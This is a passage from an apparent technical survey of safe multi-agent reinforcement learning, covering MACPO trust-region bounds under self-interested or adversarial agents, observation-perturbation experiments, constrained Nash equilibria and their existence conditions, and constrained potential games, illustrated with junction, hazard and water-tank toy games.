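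### Disclosure and turn-taking

To compute its radius in MACPO, an agent needs every other agent's threshold, present cost and multiplier νₖ. It also needs the surrogate cost of each agent that has already moved, and how far that agent moved. *SafeDiSTL* describes a related method, IsCPO, in which each agent also passes information about its optimisation to the agents that update after it.

A self-interested agent can gain by lying about these numbers. If it reports that it has no slack left, the formula gives every other agent a radius of zero. The others then stand still, leaving all their slack for the liar to use.

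An adversarial agent can instead hide how far it has moved. In the earlier example with three agents, agent 1 had a slack of 0.1 and a multiplier of 10. Suppose agent 2 moves 0.006 but reports 0.001. Agent 3 then calculates that 0.09 of the slack remains and moves the full 0.009. Together the two moves use 0.15 of slack, but agent 1 had only 0.1. An honest independent learner causes the same problem because it has no way to report anything.

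The agreed order lets each agent treat the others as fixed while it works out its own update. Jordan and colleagues observe that without such coordination, the problem no longer reduces to solving a CMDP at each step. The order also determines which agent can use the slack in the constraint. When both drivers at the junction go with probability 0.3, the limit lets the first to update raise its probability to 1/3, after which the other cannot raise its own. MACPO randomizes the order, which spreads this advantage among the agents over time.

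A self-interested driver would rather update whenever it can, even while the other driver is still calculating, so both may use the same slack. An adversarial learner does better to wait until the others have used up the slack, because any increase in cost then breaks the limit.

### A feasible start

An outsider's arrival alone can make the starting point infeasible. Two drivers who each go with probability 0.5 may both have been safe on roads with little cross traffic, but if they start to use the same junction, the chance of a collision is 0.25.

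The procedure allows no update when an iteration starts with a constraint already violated. Suppose agent 1's slack is −0.05 and its multiplier is 10. The formula then gives the other agents a radius of −0.005. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so no policy qualifies, not even an agent's current one. The theorem requires a feasible joint policy at the start of every iteration, so a single violation by the outsider also removes the guarantee for later iterations, even if the outsider follows the procedure from then on.

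Practical MACPO has a recovery step, but its benefit depends on how much of the cost the agent controls. In the hazard game, once agent 2 has learned to push every time, full recovery lowers agent 1's cost only from 0.91 to 0.90, which is still almost twice the limit.

### How quickly the bound becomes empty

Even an outsider that takes small steps makes the bound useless. With a discount of 0.99, as in the MACPO experiments, and cost advantages of at most 1, the multiplier on the KL divergence is 39,600. If agent 1 has a slack of 1 and all the surrogates are zero, the agents' policies may change by a total KL divergence of 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. A single agent that had been choosing between two actions with equal probability could use this whole total to raise the probability of one action from 0.5 to about 0.5036. The other agents could hardly check whether an outsider had kept to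 such a limit, because they would have to watch it act about 80,000 times in the same state to tell 0.5036 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence.

Now suppose the outsider takes a step of 0.01, which corresponds to a shift from 0.50 to 0.57. This adds 396 to the bound on agent 1's cost. But if each time step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The other agents cannot fix this by being cautious, because the surrogate can lower the bound by at most 100. Each advantage is at most 1 in size, and the discounted visits sum to 100.

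If advantages are at most 1, the outsider's KL term alone exceeds the largest possible cost once its step, measured in KL divergence, is larger than (1 − γ)/(4γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold is about 0.0025, which with two actions allows the probability of one to shift from 0.50 to roughly 0.536. At 0.9, the threshold is about 0.028, which allows a shift to roughly 0.62. The bound is therefore more useful when the discount factor is lower.

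*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) notes that trust-region bounds already called for very small steps with a single agent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* gives the single-agent guarantee for CPO, which permits an overshoot of √(2δ) γε/(1−γ)², where δ is the permitted average KL divergence and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, that is about 1,400ε. A single agent can respond by taking smaller steps or by testing a new policy before using it, but it cannot limit the steps or test the new policies of another agent that does not follow the procedure.

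The KL term can also be infinite. MACPO measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one, so the term is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old policy sometimes took. For example, if a driver used to wait half the time and now never waits, the term includes 0.5 × log(0.5/0), which is infinite. An outsider with a deterministic policy makes the term infinite whenever it switches actions.

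The divergence is finite in the reverse case. If a driver who always waited now goes half the time, it is log 2, or about 0.69. This change may be more dangerous, because the old data contain no example of that driver going.

Schulman and colleagues first prove their bound using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. This distance never exceeds 1, so the penalty, which uses its square, is finite. In this example the penalty is at most 39,600, a limit still far above 100.

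### What an empty bound leaves open

These results don't show that an outsider will break a limit, because the cost could be 0 even with an upper bound of 396. The KL divergence measures the size of a policy change but not its direction, so a change that lowers the cost can add as much to the bound as one that raises it. In the hazard game, agent 2 might change its probability of pushing from 0.5 to either 0.57 or 0.43. Both changes have the same KL divergence, but one raises agent 1's cost by 0.063 and the other lowers it by 0.063.

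Self-interest can even favour safety, as when a driver avoids collisions because paying for repairs would reduce their reward. Predicting what a particular outsider will do requires knowing its reward and how it learns, and the bound uses neither. Showing that a violation will occur requires either an experiment or a calculation for a particular game, like the one that gave 0.91 above.

### Trained teams with disturbed observations

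The closest large set of measurements comes from *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026). They slightly altered what some of the agents observed in teams that had already learned to cooperate under safety constraints. In one task, six agents jointly control simulated robot hands. The four algorithms were MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two methods that learn from stored past experience, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag.

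The alterations changed each number in an affected agent's observation by at most 0.06. The table gives mean results per episode for alterations aimed at raising the cost. One column gives the cost when three agents instead received random noise of the same maximum size.

| Algorithm | Cost: no agents affected | Cost: one | Cost: two | Cost: three | Cost: random noise on three | Reward: no agents affected | Reward: three |
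| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 128.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 542.7 | 552.4 |

Costs rose for every algorithm and kept rising as more agents were affected. Rewards did not fall, so an operator who monitored only the team's reward would have missed the problem. MACPO's cost nearly doubled with three agents affected, but random noise raised it almost as much. Faulty sensors might therefore be nearly as dangerous as an intelligent adversary for MACPO and HASAC-Lag on this task. Targeted alterations raised MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost, but random noise had no effect on it. The results vary a good deal around these means, by about 40 in either direction for MACPO.

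Zhu and colleagues count an attack as effective if it raises the cost at all, a weaker test than whether it breaks a limit. They also assume the adversary has full access to the global state and the trained models, so the targeted figures are for a very well-informed opponent.

They derive an upper bound on the damage as well. For m affected agents and alterations of size at most ε, the one-step increase in expected cost is at most

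2m²εLK( p + γ/(1−γ) ),

where L measures how sharply the agents' policies respond to a change in their observations, K caps one agent's influence on the cost, and p is the largest probability of moving from the present state into an unsafe one. The bound is quadratic in the number of affected agents, so it is nine times as large for three agents as for one. Over a whole episode there is a further term that grows with m³ε², because altered actions also change which states the team visits.

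Here too, the growth of the upper bound was a poor guide to the growth of the measured costs, which was much slower. Going from one affected agent to three multiplied the increase in cost by between 1.6 (MACPO) and 3.2 (WCMASAC). Larger alterations did not always raise the cost more, although the one-step bound grows in proportion to their size.

The unaffected agents can sometimes reduce the damage. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is exactly at its limit, these agents have a response that cancels a small increase in cost, to a first approximation. The proof assumes that their actions can influence the cost there. The careful driver at the junction has that influence, but agent 1 in the hazard game has almost no influence over its cost.

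These experiments test fixed policies under altered inputs, not self-interested learning. The affected agents have no goals of their own, and no agent updates its policy during the test. The affected agents can also only do what their trained policies would do after a slightly different observation, whereas an agent that actually departed from the procedure could choose any action and keep adjusting as the others responded. On the other hand, a self-interested agent would not be trying to raise anyone's cost.

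### Experiments in which the other agent learns

Few experiments train a constrained agent alongside another learner with different goals. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* reports that most work on safe multi-agent learning addresses cooperative settings. Even some research that uses terms from non-cooperative game theory addresses cooperative settings. For example, Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, prove their convergence result for cooperative games.

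One exception is *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024), in which two vehicles, each with its own reward and cost limit, learn together in simulated merges, roundabouts, intersections and racetracks. The leader chooses its action by predicting the follower's best response, and the follower sees that action before choosing its own. Zheng and Gu report better reward and safety than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both vehicles are self-interested, but they accept their assigned roles and apply their own cost limits, so neither is an agent that does not follow the procedure.

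Fan and colleagues train a driving agent and an adversary against each other. One constraint limits the driving agent's collision risk, and another keeps its actions similar whether or not the adversary has altered its observations. The success rate was at least 27.9% better than that of earlier methods. But the adversary alters observations and does not drive a car itself, so the results do not show what happens when another road user learns to take risks.

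*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the surrounding drivers the adversaries. They learn to cause failures for a car that has finished its training, so only the drivers learn. The paper measures the damage as a drop in the car's cumulative reward, which does not show whether the car broke a safety limit.

A learning outsider can change its behaviour in response to the constrained agent's policy, which fixed opponents and fixed disturbances cannot do. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) criticises methods that prepare for a fixed set of possible environments for ignoring this, and describes itself as the first work on safety-constrained learning against an adversary that adapts to the agent's policy. A direct test would train a constrained agent beside a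 learner that pursues its own reward and ignores the limit, and record how often the limit is broken as both keep learning. None of these driving experiments does that.

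## Constrained Nash equilibrium and what it promises

Drivers with different destinations don't share a common reward, but they can still reach a constrained Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, no driver can gain by changing policy alone while respecting the constraints, though a driver willing to violate them might.

### The definition

A joint policy π\* is a constrained Nash equilibrium if Cⱼ(π\*) ≤ αⱼ for every j and if, for every agent i,

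Rᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) ≤ Rᵢ(π\*) for every πᵢ such that Cⱼ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) ≤ αⱼ for all j.

Here (πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) is the joint policy in which agent i uses πᵢ and the others keep their parts of π\*. Learning algorithms usually get only close to an equilibrium, so Alatur and colleagues aim for an ε-Nash policy, whose definition replaces the right-hand side with Rᵢ(π\*) + ε. The policy must still meet every limit.

A deviation that breaks a limit does not count against a constrained Nash equilibrium, however profitable it is. In the junction game, where the limit is pq ≤ 0.1, suppose both drivers go with probability √0.1, or about 0.316. Either driver could raise their payoff from 0.316 to 1 by always going, but the chance of a collision would then be 0.316, which is over the limit, so the original pair of strategies is still an equilibrium. Without the limit, the only Nash equilibrium would be for both drivers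 always to go.

The junction game has a curve of constrained equilibria. Given q, the first driver's best feasible choice is the smaller of 0.1/q and 1. If q is below 0.1, the first driver always goes, but the second driver could then raise q to 0.1, so the pair is not an equilibrium. If q is at least 0.1, the first driver's best choice makes pq equal to 0.1, and the second driver cannot go more often without breaking the constraint. The equilibria are therefore the points with pq = 0.1, from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1). At each end of the curve, one driver earns ten times as much as the other, and in the middle both earn 0.316. The pair (0.3, 0.3) lies just off the curve. Either driver could gain about 0.033 by changing policy alone, so the pair is an ε-Nash policy for ε = 0.034.

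### Whose limits a deviation must respect

*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) uses a different rule for deviations, in which each agent has its own limits and a deviating agent must keep only those. The choice of rule makes no difference when all agents share the same limits, but otherwise it can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

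In the hazard game, agent 2 earns a reward of 1 for pushing agent 1, and only agent 1 has a limit, 0.461. Suppose agent 1's reward is the same whatever it does. If agent 2 may consider only policies that keep agent 1 within its limit, equilibria exist, and in all of them agent 2 pushes between 49% and 51.2% of the time. If agent 2 instead has to respect only its own limits, its best policy is to push all the time, because it has none. Agent 1 then cannot stay within its limit, so no joint policy is both feasible and stable.

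### Generalised Nash equilibrium

Mathematicians and economists studied these equilibria, usually called generalised Nash equilibria, well before anyone applied them to Markov games. Alatur and colleagues present their definition as an extension of the one in a 2010 survey by Facchinei and Kanzow. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* traces the existence results back to Debreu (1952) and Rosen (1965). Debreu allowed each player a separate constraint but assumed that every player has a feasible choice whatever the others do, which is not true of Agent 1 in the hazard game.

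Rosen dropped that assumption for players who share their constraints, and instead required the feasible region to be jointly convex, meaning that any average of two feasible joint strategies is also feasible. The junction game's feasible region is not jointly convex, because the midpoint of the equilibria (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) is (0.55, 0.55), where the chance of a collision is about 0.30, three times the limit. Any constraint that multiplies the players' probabilities is likely to have this problem.

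The 2025 work proves that an equilibrium exists under shared constraints without either assumption. It requires each player's feasible set to be convex when the others' strategies are fixed, and each player's reward to be concave in their own strategy. Wherever some constraints hold with equality, each player must also be able to loosen all of them at once by changing their own strategy. In one example, two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, with (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) between 1/111 and 1/11. An equilibrium exists even though the feasible region is two separate curved pieces and a player who chooses exactly ½ leaves the other with no feasible choice.

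In the proof, players choose their best responses one after another, because simultaneous best responses could leave the feasible region. The proof then shows that each connected piece of the region can shrink continuously to a point within itself, and concludes by applying a fixed-point theorem for such sets. The result covers static games, where each player chooses once. It does not carry over directly to Markov games, because an agent's feasible policies need not form a convex set even when the other agents keep their policies fixed. Averaging policies does not average their costs, for the same reason that it did not average the rewards in the button example.

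Proving that an equilibrium exists also does not make it easy to compute. According to *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023), the efficient algorithms for generalised Nash equilibria need even stronger assumptions than efficient algorithms for ordinary Nash equilibria do.

### Why a Markov game has an equilibrium

Altman and Shwartz (2000) proved the basic existence theorem for constrained Markov games. They considered games with finitely many states and actions, in which each agent has its own constraints. If a Slater condition holds, such a game with discounted costs has a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) summarises the approach, which relies on the occupancy measures of single-agent theory.

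When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i's best responses are the solutions of the linear programme for its CMDP. The proof works with occupancy measures because the solutions of a linear programme form a convex set, whereas the corresponding policies might not. For simplicity, suppose the game can start in any state, so that every occupancy measure determines a policy in every state.

The next step is to show that agent i's set of feasible policies changes continuously as the others' policies change. Suppose agent i has a policy that exactly meets its limit αᵢ, and a small change by another agent raises its cost. That policy is no longer feasible, but the Slater condition supplies a second policy whose cost is some amount ξ below the limit. Mixing the two occupancy measures, with a small weight t on the safer one, gives a policy that costs at most αᵢ − tξ before the other agent's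 change. If that change is small enough, the mixture stays feasible after it. Smaller changes allow smaller values of t, so agent i always has a feasible policy close to its original one. A slight change by the others therefore cannot suddenly remove a large part of agent i's feasible set or cause its best attainable reward to drop suddenly. So if the others' policies converge, and agent i's best responses to them converge too, the limit of those responses is a best response to the limit of the others' policies.

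The best-response map takes a list of occupancy measures, one for each agent, converts them to policies, and returns the set of all lists of best responses to those policies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies because the map assigns a non-empty convex set to each point of a compact convex set and has the continuity property just described. The theorem guarantees that some list belongs to its own set of best responses. Under that list, every agent does as well as it can against the others while staying within its own limits, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

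When the other agents' policies are stationary, a stationary policy is optimal in the resulting CMDP. At equilibrium, therefore, no agent could do better by switching to a policy that depends on the whole history, either.

It is simpler to show that an equilibrium exists when the game has a potential function. Alatur and colleagues prove that any feasible policy that maximises the potential is an equilibrium.

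### Two Slater conditions

The ordinary Slater condition for games states that for every π₋ᵢ, agent i has some policy πᵢ with Cᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) < αᵢ. The safer policy may depend on what the others do. The uniform condition requires a single policy πᵢ and a margin ξ > 0 such that

Cᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ αᵢ − ξ for every π₋ᵢ.

According to Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, Altman and Shwartz needed only the ordinary Slater condition. Altman and colleagues assume the uniform one and call it the strong Slater condition. Some later work also describes Altman and Shwartz's condition as strong, so the name does not reliably identify which condition is meant.

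Both conditions hold in the junction game, because a driver who always waits causes no collisions whatever the other driver does. Only the ordinary condition holds in a game about a water tank. One operator runs a pump, which adds a unit of water with probability p, and the other opens a drain, which removes a unit with probability q. Both must keep the expected change in the water level between −0.4 and 0.4. The pump operator can always keep it strictly inside these limits by setting p equal to q. But no single p is safe against every q, because p must be at most 0.4 if the drain stays shut and at least 0.6 if it is always open.

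Under the uniform condition, an independent learner has a fallback policy that it can use without knowing anything about the other agents, whereas under the ordinary condition a safe policy exists, but a learner that cannot observe the others' policies may not know which one it is. The tank example needs two limits to show a difference between the conditions because, in a finite discounted game with two agents and one limit for each, the minimax theorem for zero-sum games makes them equivalent.

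### What fails without them

Suppose the first driver at the junction must avoid collisions entirely, so its limit is pq ≤ 0. The second car is a patrol car with no limit. It earns 1 for going when the first driver goes, loses 1 for going when the first driver waits, and earns nothing for waiting. The first driver can always meet the limit by waiting, but can never bring pq below 0, so the Slater condition fails.

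This game has no equilibrium if each car only has to respect its own limits. If the patrol car always waits, the first driver always goes, and then the patrol car does better by going. If the patrol car goes with any positive probability q, the first driver must always wait, and then the patrol car does better by waiting. The first driver's best probability of going therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as q rises above zero, and the existence proof has to exclude such jumps. Altman and colleagues point out that continuity can fail this way even with a single agent.

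Raising the limit to 0.1 restores an equilibrium, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. The patrol car is then indifferent between going and waiting, and 0.5 is the highest value of p that the first driver's limit allows. Any positive limit below one half also gives an equilibrium at p = 0.5, with q equal to twice the limit.

The tank shows another failure, in which equilibria exist but mean very little. Suppose each operator earns 1 whenever its own machine runs, and the expected water level must not change. Then p must equal q, so neither operator can change its strategy alone without breaking the limit. Every feasible pair is therefore an equilibrium, including (0, 0), where both machines are idle, although both operators would prefer (1, 1). If the limit allows even a small change in the water level, only (1, 1) remains an equilibrium, because from any other feasible pair at least one operator can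 run its machine a little more.

Limits may also be too strict for any equilibrium to exist. Arslan, Demirkol and Yüksel (2015), in *On Games With Coupled Constraints*, study players who each try to reach a target utility using as few resources as possible. They find that an equilibrium exists only for certain targets. For example, suppose two radio transmitters each need power at least t times the sum of the other's power and some background noise. With t = 0.5, both can transmit at the same power as the noise. With t = 1, each would need more power than the other, so no pair of power levels works.

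### Beyond finite games

Altman and colleagues extend the existence result to agents that each have their own state. An agent's actions affect only its own state, but its costs can depend on all agents' states and actions. In their example, mobile phones send signals to one base station and interfere with one another. Each phone observes the quality of its own radio channel and has a limit on its average transmission power.

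The theorem assumes that the phones do not observe their own costs during play, because an agent could use those costs to infer what the others are doing. The independent learners in Jordan and colleagues' protocol do observe their costs, so they have some indirect information about their neighbours that the agents in the theorem lack.

The 2021 theorem by Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau allows a continuum of states, such as a car's exact position, under the ordinary Slater condition. In exchange it requires rewards, costs and transitions to be additive (the ARAT in the title stands for additive reward and additive transition). A cost, for instance, must have the form

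cᵢ(s,a₁,a₂) = cᵢ¹(s,a₁) + cᵢ²(s,a₂).

The additivity assumption excludes collisions between two cars from the model. If neither car causes a collision by going while the other waits, additivity implies that they cause none when both go.

A road divided into many short stretches shows why the restriction is needed. Suppose both drivers go on the odd-numbered stretches and wait on the even-numbered ones. As the stretches get shorter, each driver's policy, averaged over any fixed length of road, approaches going with probability one half. But these drivers both go at once half the time, while two drivers who independently went with probability one half would do so only a quarter of the time. The limit of the separate policies therefore gives the wrong collision cost, and the continuity argument fails. The problem does not arise with additive costs, because only each driver's own average matters,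 or with finitely many states, because policies cannot then alternate ever more finely.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, replace additivity with a direct assumption that rewards, costs and transitions vary continuously with the separate policies. They also drop discounting and study absorbing games, in which play eventually enters a set of states with no further rewards or costs, as when every car has reached its destination. Without discounting, an occupancy measure could be infinite, so the expected time before absorption must be finite under every joint policy, including correlated ones. The expected time remaining after n steps must also shrink to zero uniformly over all stationary policies. Discounted games are a special case, because discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the game with probability 1 − γ after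 each step.

The proof also removes the assumption above that the game can start in any state. It adds a small probability of starting in the other states, finds an equilibrium of the altered game, and lets that probability go to zero. A limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game.

### Finding equilibria by minimising regret

A fixed-point theorem does not provide a method for finding the equilibrium. Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, turn the search into an optimisation problem for two classes of constrained game. The dual of the same linear programme for each agent's best response gives an upper bound on what the agent could earn against the others' current policies. They choose policies and dual variables to minimise the total gap between these bounds and what the agents actually earn. The gap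 is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

In the junction game, the smallest possible gap at (0.3, 0.3) is about 0.067, the sum of the two drivers' possible gains of 0.033 each. The gap is zero on the curve pq = 0.1.

Singh and Hemachandra consider two classes of game. In one, there are two players, only one of whom influences the state. In the other, which Altman and colleagues studied, every agent has its own state. If there are two players and neither's constraints depend on the other's policy, the problem reduces to a quadratic programme, which some algorithms can solve in a finite number of steps. The programme is not convex, so general-purpose solvers can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. The quadratic case does not cover coupled limits such as pq ≤ 0.1. Singh and Hemachandra knew of no comparable characterisation for constrained Markov games in general.

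### Why respect a limit that protects someone else?

In *Constrained Games*, Altman and Solan (2009) show that the equilibria of a constrained game depend on how much each player cares whether the others meet their constraints, as well as on each player's own reward and constraints. They compare three such attitudes and find that they lead to completely different equilibria. For a general class of games with partial information, they focus on players who do not care whether the others meet their constraints.

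In the junction game, the equilibria depend on which drivers respect the collision limit, even when the road, the rewards and the possible actions stay the same. If both drivers respect it, every point with pq = 0.1 is an equilibrium. If only the first does, the second always goes, and the only equilibrium is (0.1, 1). If neither does, both always go and are certain to collide.

An indifferent agent is dangerous only if it gains from actions that harm others, whereas an adversary will harm them without any such gain. Suppose pushing agent 1 in the hazard game takes agent 2 a little effort and brings it no reward. An indifferent agent 2 then never pushes, so agent 1 is safe, but an adversary that wants agent 1 to exceed its limit still pushes every time.

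It is sometimes reasonable to assume that every agent respects a shared limit. A network link cannot carry more traffic than its capacity, so no joint policy can exceed it. A regulator could hold both drivers responsible for any collision, which would make the limit a constraint on each driver. But if agent 2 gains from pushing and nobody holds it responsible for agent 1's injuries, the definition used by Alatur and colleagues assumes that agent 2 will hold back when it has no reason to. An equilibrium under that definition then predicts agent 2's behavior poorly, though it may still be a reasonable target for a designer who controls both agents.

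### Safety on the way to an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a property of one joint policy, so it places no limit on costs while the agents are still learning. Suppose both drivers start by going with probability 0.2, and each then switches to its best feasible response to the other's last policy. Each calculates that it may go with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. When both do so, the chance of a collision is 0.25. Each then returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. The chance of a collision alternates between 0.04 and 0.25, averaging 0.145, and the drivers never reach an equilibrium.

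The same thing happens from any starting point off the curve, as long as both probabilities are between 0.1 and 1. If the drivers simultaneously update p to 0.1/q and q to 0.1/p, and do this twice, they return to where they began. Every move in this cycle looks feasible to the driver who makes it.

### Safety after a deviation

Self-interested drivers use up all the slack the limit allows, so every equilibrium of the junction game lies exactly at the limit, and even small errors can put the drivers over it.

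Deliberate deviations do more damage. If the second driver switches to always going, the chance of a collision rises to p, the first driver's probability of going. If the first driver deviates this way instead, it rises to q. Safety against either deviation would require both p and q to be at most 0.1, but then pq would be at most 0.01, which is too low for an equilibrium. So in every equilibrium of this game, at least one driver can break the limit by deviating. At (0.1, 1), for example, the second driver cannot break it, but the first can make a collision certain.

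### Agreement on which equilibrium to play

Two drivers can exceed the collision limit even when each plays a policy from an equilibrium that satisfies it. Suppose the first driver plays its part of (1, 0.1) and the second plays its part of (0.1, 1). Both always go, so they collide with certainty, which is ten times the limit. If each driver instead follows the other equilibrium, both go with probability 0.1. The chance of a collision is then only 0.01, but each driver earns 0.1 when both could have earned 0.316.

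More generally, suppose the first driver aims for an equilibrium in which it goes with probability p, while the second aims for one in which the first goes with probability p′. The second driver then goes with probability 0.1/p′, so the chance of a collision is 0.1 × p/p′. This exceeds the limit exactly when p is greater than p′, meaning the first driver goes more often than the second expects. Each driver earns most at the end of the curve that favours it, so self-interest tends to make p greater than p′.

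Ordinary games can also have several equilibria, and players who fail to agree on one may lose reward. In a constrained game, failing to agree can make them unsafe. Suppose two manufacturers each train a pair of cars, and one pair settles on (1, 0.1) and the other on (0.1, 1). Each pair passes its own safety test. If the first car from the first pair then meets the second car from the other pair at a junction, both will go.

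## Potential games and why a price on cost can select an unsafe policy

In some games, one function of the joint policy captures every agent's incentives, even though the agents have different rewards. Alatur and colleagues built a class of constrained games on this property because it gives a direct way to identify equilibria. With several agents, the Lagrange multiplier that solves the dual problem can make an unsafe joint policy look as good as any safe one. Handling the limits with multipliers, as one does for a single agent, can therefore select an unsafe policy even when such a function exists.

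### The potential function

A function Φ of the joint policy is a potential function if, for every agent i, every joint policy π and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

Rᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(π) = Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π).

A Markov game is a Markov potential game if it has a function Φ, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's expected reward when that agent alone changes its policy. With limits on expected costs, it becomes a constrained Markov potential game (CMPG). Jordan and colleagues require a potential for every starting state, whereas Alatur and colleagues require one only for the given distribution of starting states. The agents usually don't know Φ, which is used mainly in proofs.

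In a fully cooperative game, Φ is the shared reward. In the junction game, where the drivers earn p and q, Φ is p + q.

### Which conflicts have a potential

Congestion is the classic example. Two drivers each choose between a short road and a long one. The short road takes 1 minute for a lone driver but 3 minutes each if both use it, and the long road always takes 2. Φ is the negative of a sum that counts, for each road, the lone-driver delay for the first car and the shared-road delay for the second. With both cars on the short road, Φ is −(1 + 3) = −4. If one driver moves to the long road, its own delay falls from 3 minutes to 2, and Φ rises by the same amount, to −(1 + 2) = −3. The other driver's delay also falls, from 3 minutes to 1, but Φ does not include that gain.

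The construction works for any number of drivers and roads and goes back to Rosenthal (1973). *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) treats potential games and congestion games as equivalent, following Monderer and Shapley (1996). Limits are easy to add. In a routing example in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, five players send flow through a network where two links have limited capacity. Each player's cost includes the full cost of every link it uses, while the potential counts each link's cost only once.

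The potential can rise while every agent's reward falls. At the single-lane bridge, where each driver earns 1 only if it goes while the other waits, the potential is p + q − pq. When the drivers moved in turn from 0.5 to 0.6, the potential rose from 0.75 to 0.84, but both drivers' rewards fell from 0.25 to 0.24. The potential reaches its maximum of 1 whenever at least one driver always goes, even if both always go and neither earns anything.

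Matching pennies, a game of pure opposition, has no potential. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whichever player is losing can gain 2 by turning their coin over, and four such moves return the coins to where they started. A potential would rise by 2 with each move, so it would need two values, 8 apart, for the same pair of coins, which is impossible.

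The same holds for nearly every one-step game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a game has a potential φ, the first player's reward must be φ(a₁,a₂) + f(a₂) for some function f, and the second player's must be φ(a₁,a₂) + g(a₁) for some g. If the two rewards also sum to zero, the first player's reward is (f(a₂) − g(a₁))/2. Each player's best action then doesn't depend on what the other does.

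A game can be a potential game even if one agent seriously harms another. In the hazard game, agent 2 earns 1 for pushing and agent 1's reward is constant, so Φ is the probability of a push. If each push also reduced agent 1's reward by 100, Φ would not change, because agent 1 cannot affect how often agent 2 pushes.

### A condition that guarantees a potential

To show that a one-step game has a potential, it is enough to check the deterministic actions. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* proves that if φ(a) is a potential for these actions, its expected value is a potential for random policies.

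A game with several steps can have a potential in every state and still not be a potential game. Suppose the players in matching pennies earn nothing when they show their coins, but the coins determine the next state. If the coins match, the players go to a state where the first collects 1 from the second, whatever either does there. If they differ, the players go to a state where the second collects 1 from the first. Within each state, no action affects anyone's immediate reward, so any constant is a potential. But the game as a whole is still matching pennies, which has no potential.

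Two conditions together are sufficient. The first is that each agent's reward has the form

rᵢ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + dᵢ(s,a₋ᵢ),

a common part plus a part that does not depend on the agent's own action. The second is that actions do not affect which state comes next. The potential is then the expected discounted total of φ. The remaining part of Rᵢ, the expected total of dᵢ, depends only on the others' policies and on the sequence of states, and agent i influences neither. Rush-hour traffic that builds up and clears regardless of what a few drivers do would satisfy the second condition, but a collision that blocks the road would violate it. If all the dᵢ are zero, the game is cooperative and the second condition is unnecessary.

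### A feasible maximum is an equilibrium

Let π\* maximise Φ among the feasible joint policies. If an agent could gain by switching to another policy that keeps the joint policy feasible, Φ would rise by the same amount, so π\* would not be a maximiser. Hence π\* is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

This proof by Alatur and colleagues also shows, with little extra work, that an equilibrium exists. With finitely many states and actions, Φ is continuous and the feasible joint policies form a closed, bounded set, so Φ has a maximum on that set whenever any policy is feasible. The argument doesn't require a Slater condition or a fixed-point theorem, but every agent must still respect every limit, including limits that protect someone else.

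An equilibrium need not maximise the potential. Every point with pq = 0.1 is an equilibrium of the junction game, but p + q varies along that curve. It is 1.1 at the two ends, where one driver always goes, and falls to a minimum of about 0.63 in the middle, where both drivers earn the same. Maximising the potential therefore selects the most unequal equilibria.

Finding a maximiser is also hard. Alatur and colleagues point out that the problem becomes intractable as the number of agents grows, because the constraints couple the agents' policies, so the problem can't be split into parts and solved separately.

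### Putting a price on the cost

Suppose every agent pays λ for each unit of a shared cost, so that its reward becomes rᵢ − λc. The new game has the potential Φ − λC. When one agent changes its policy, Φ changes by as much as that agent's original reward, and λC changes by as much as its payments. Adding the constant λα makes no difference, so the Lagrangian

L(π,λ) = Φ(π) + λ(α − C(π))

is the potential of an ordinary game without constraints. This works because everyone pays the same price for the same cost. Private multipliers for individual limits, as in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, generally don't preserve the potential.

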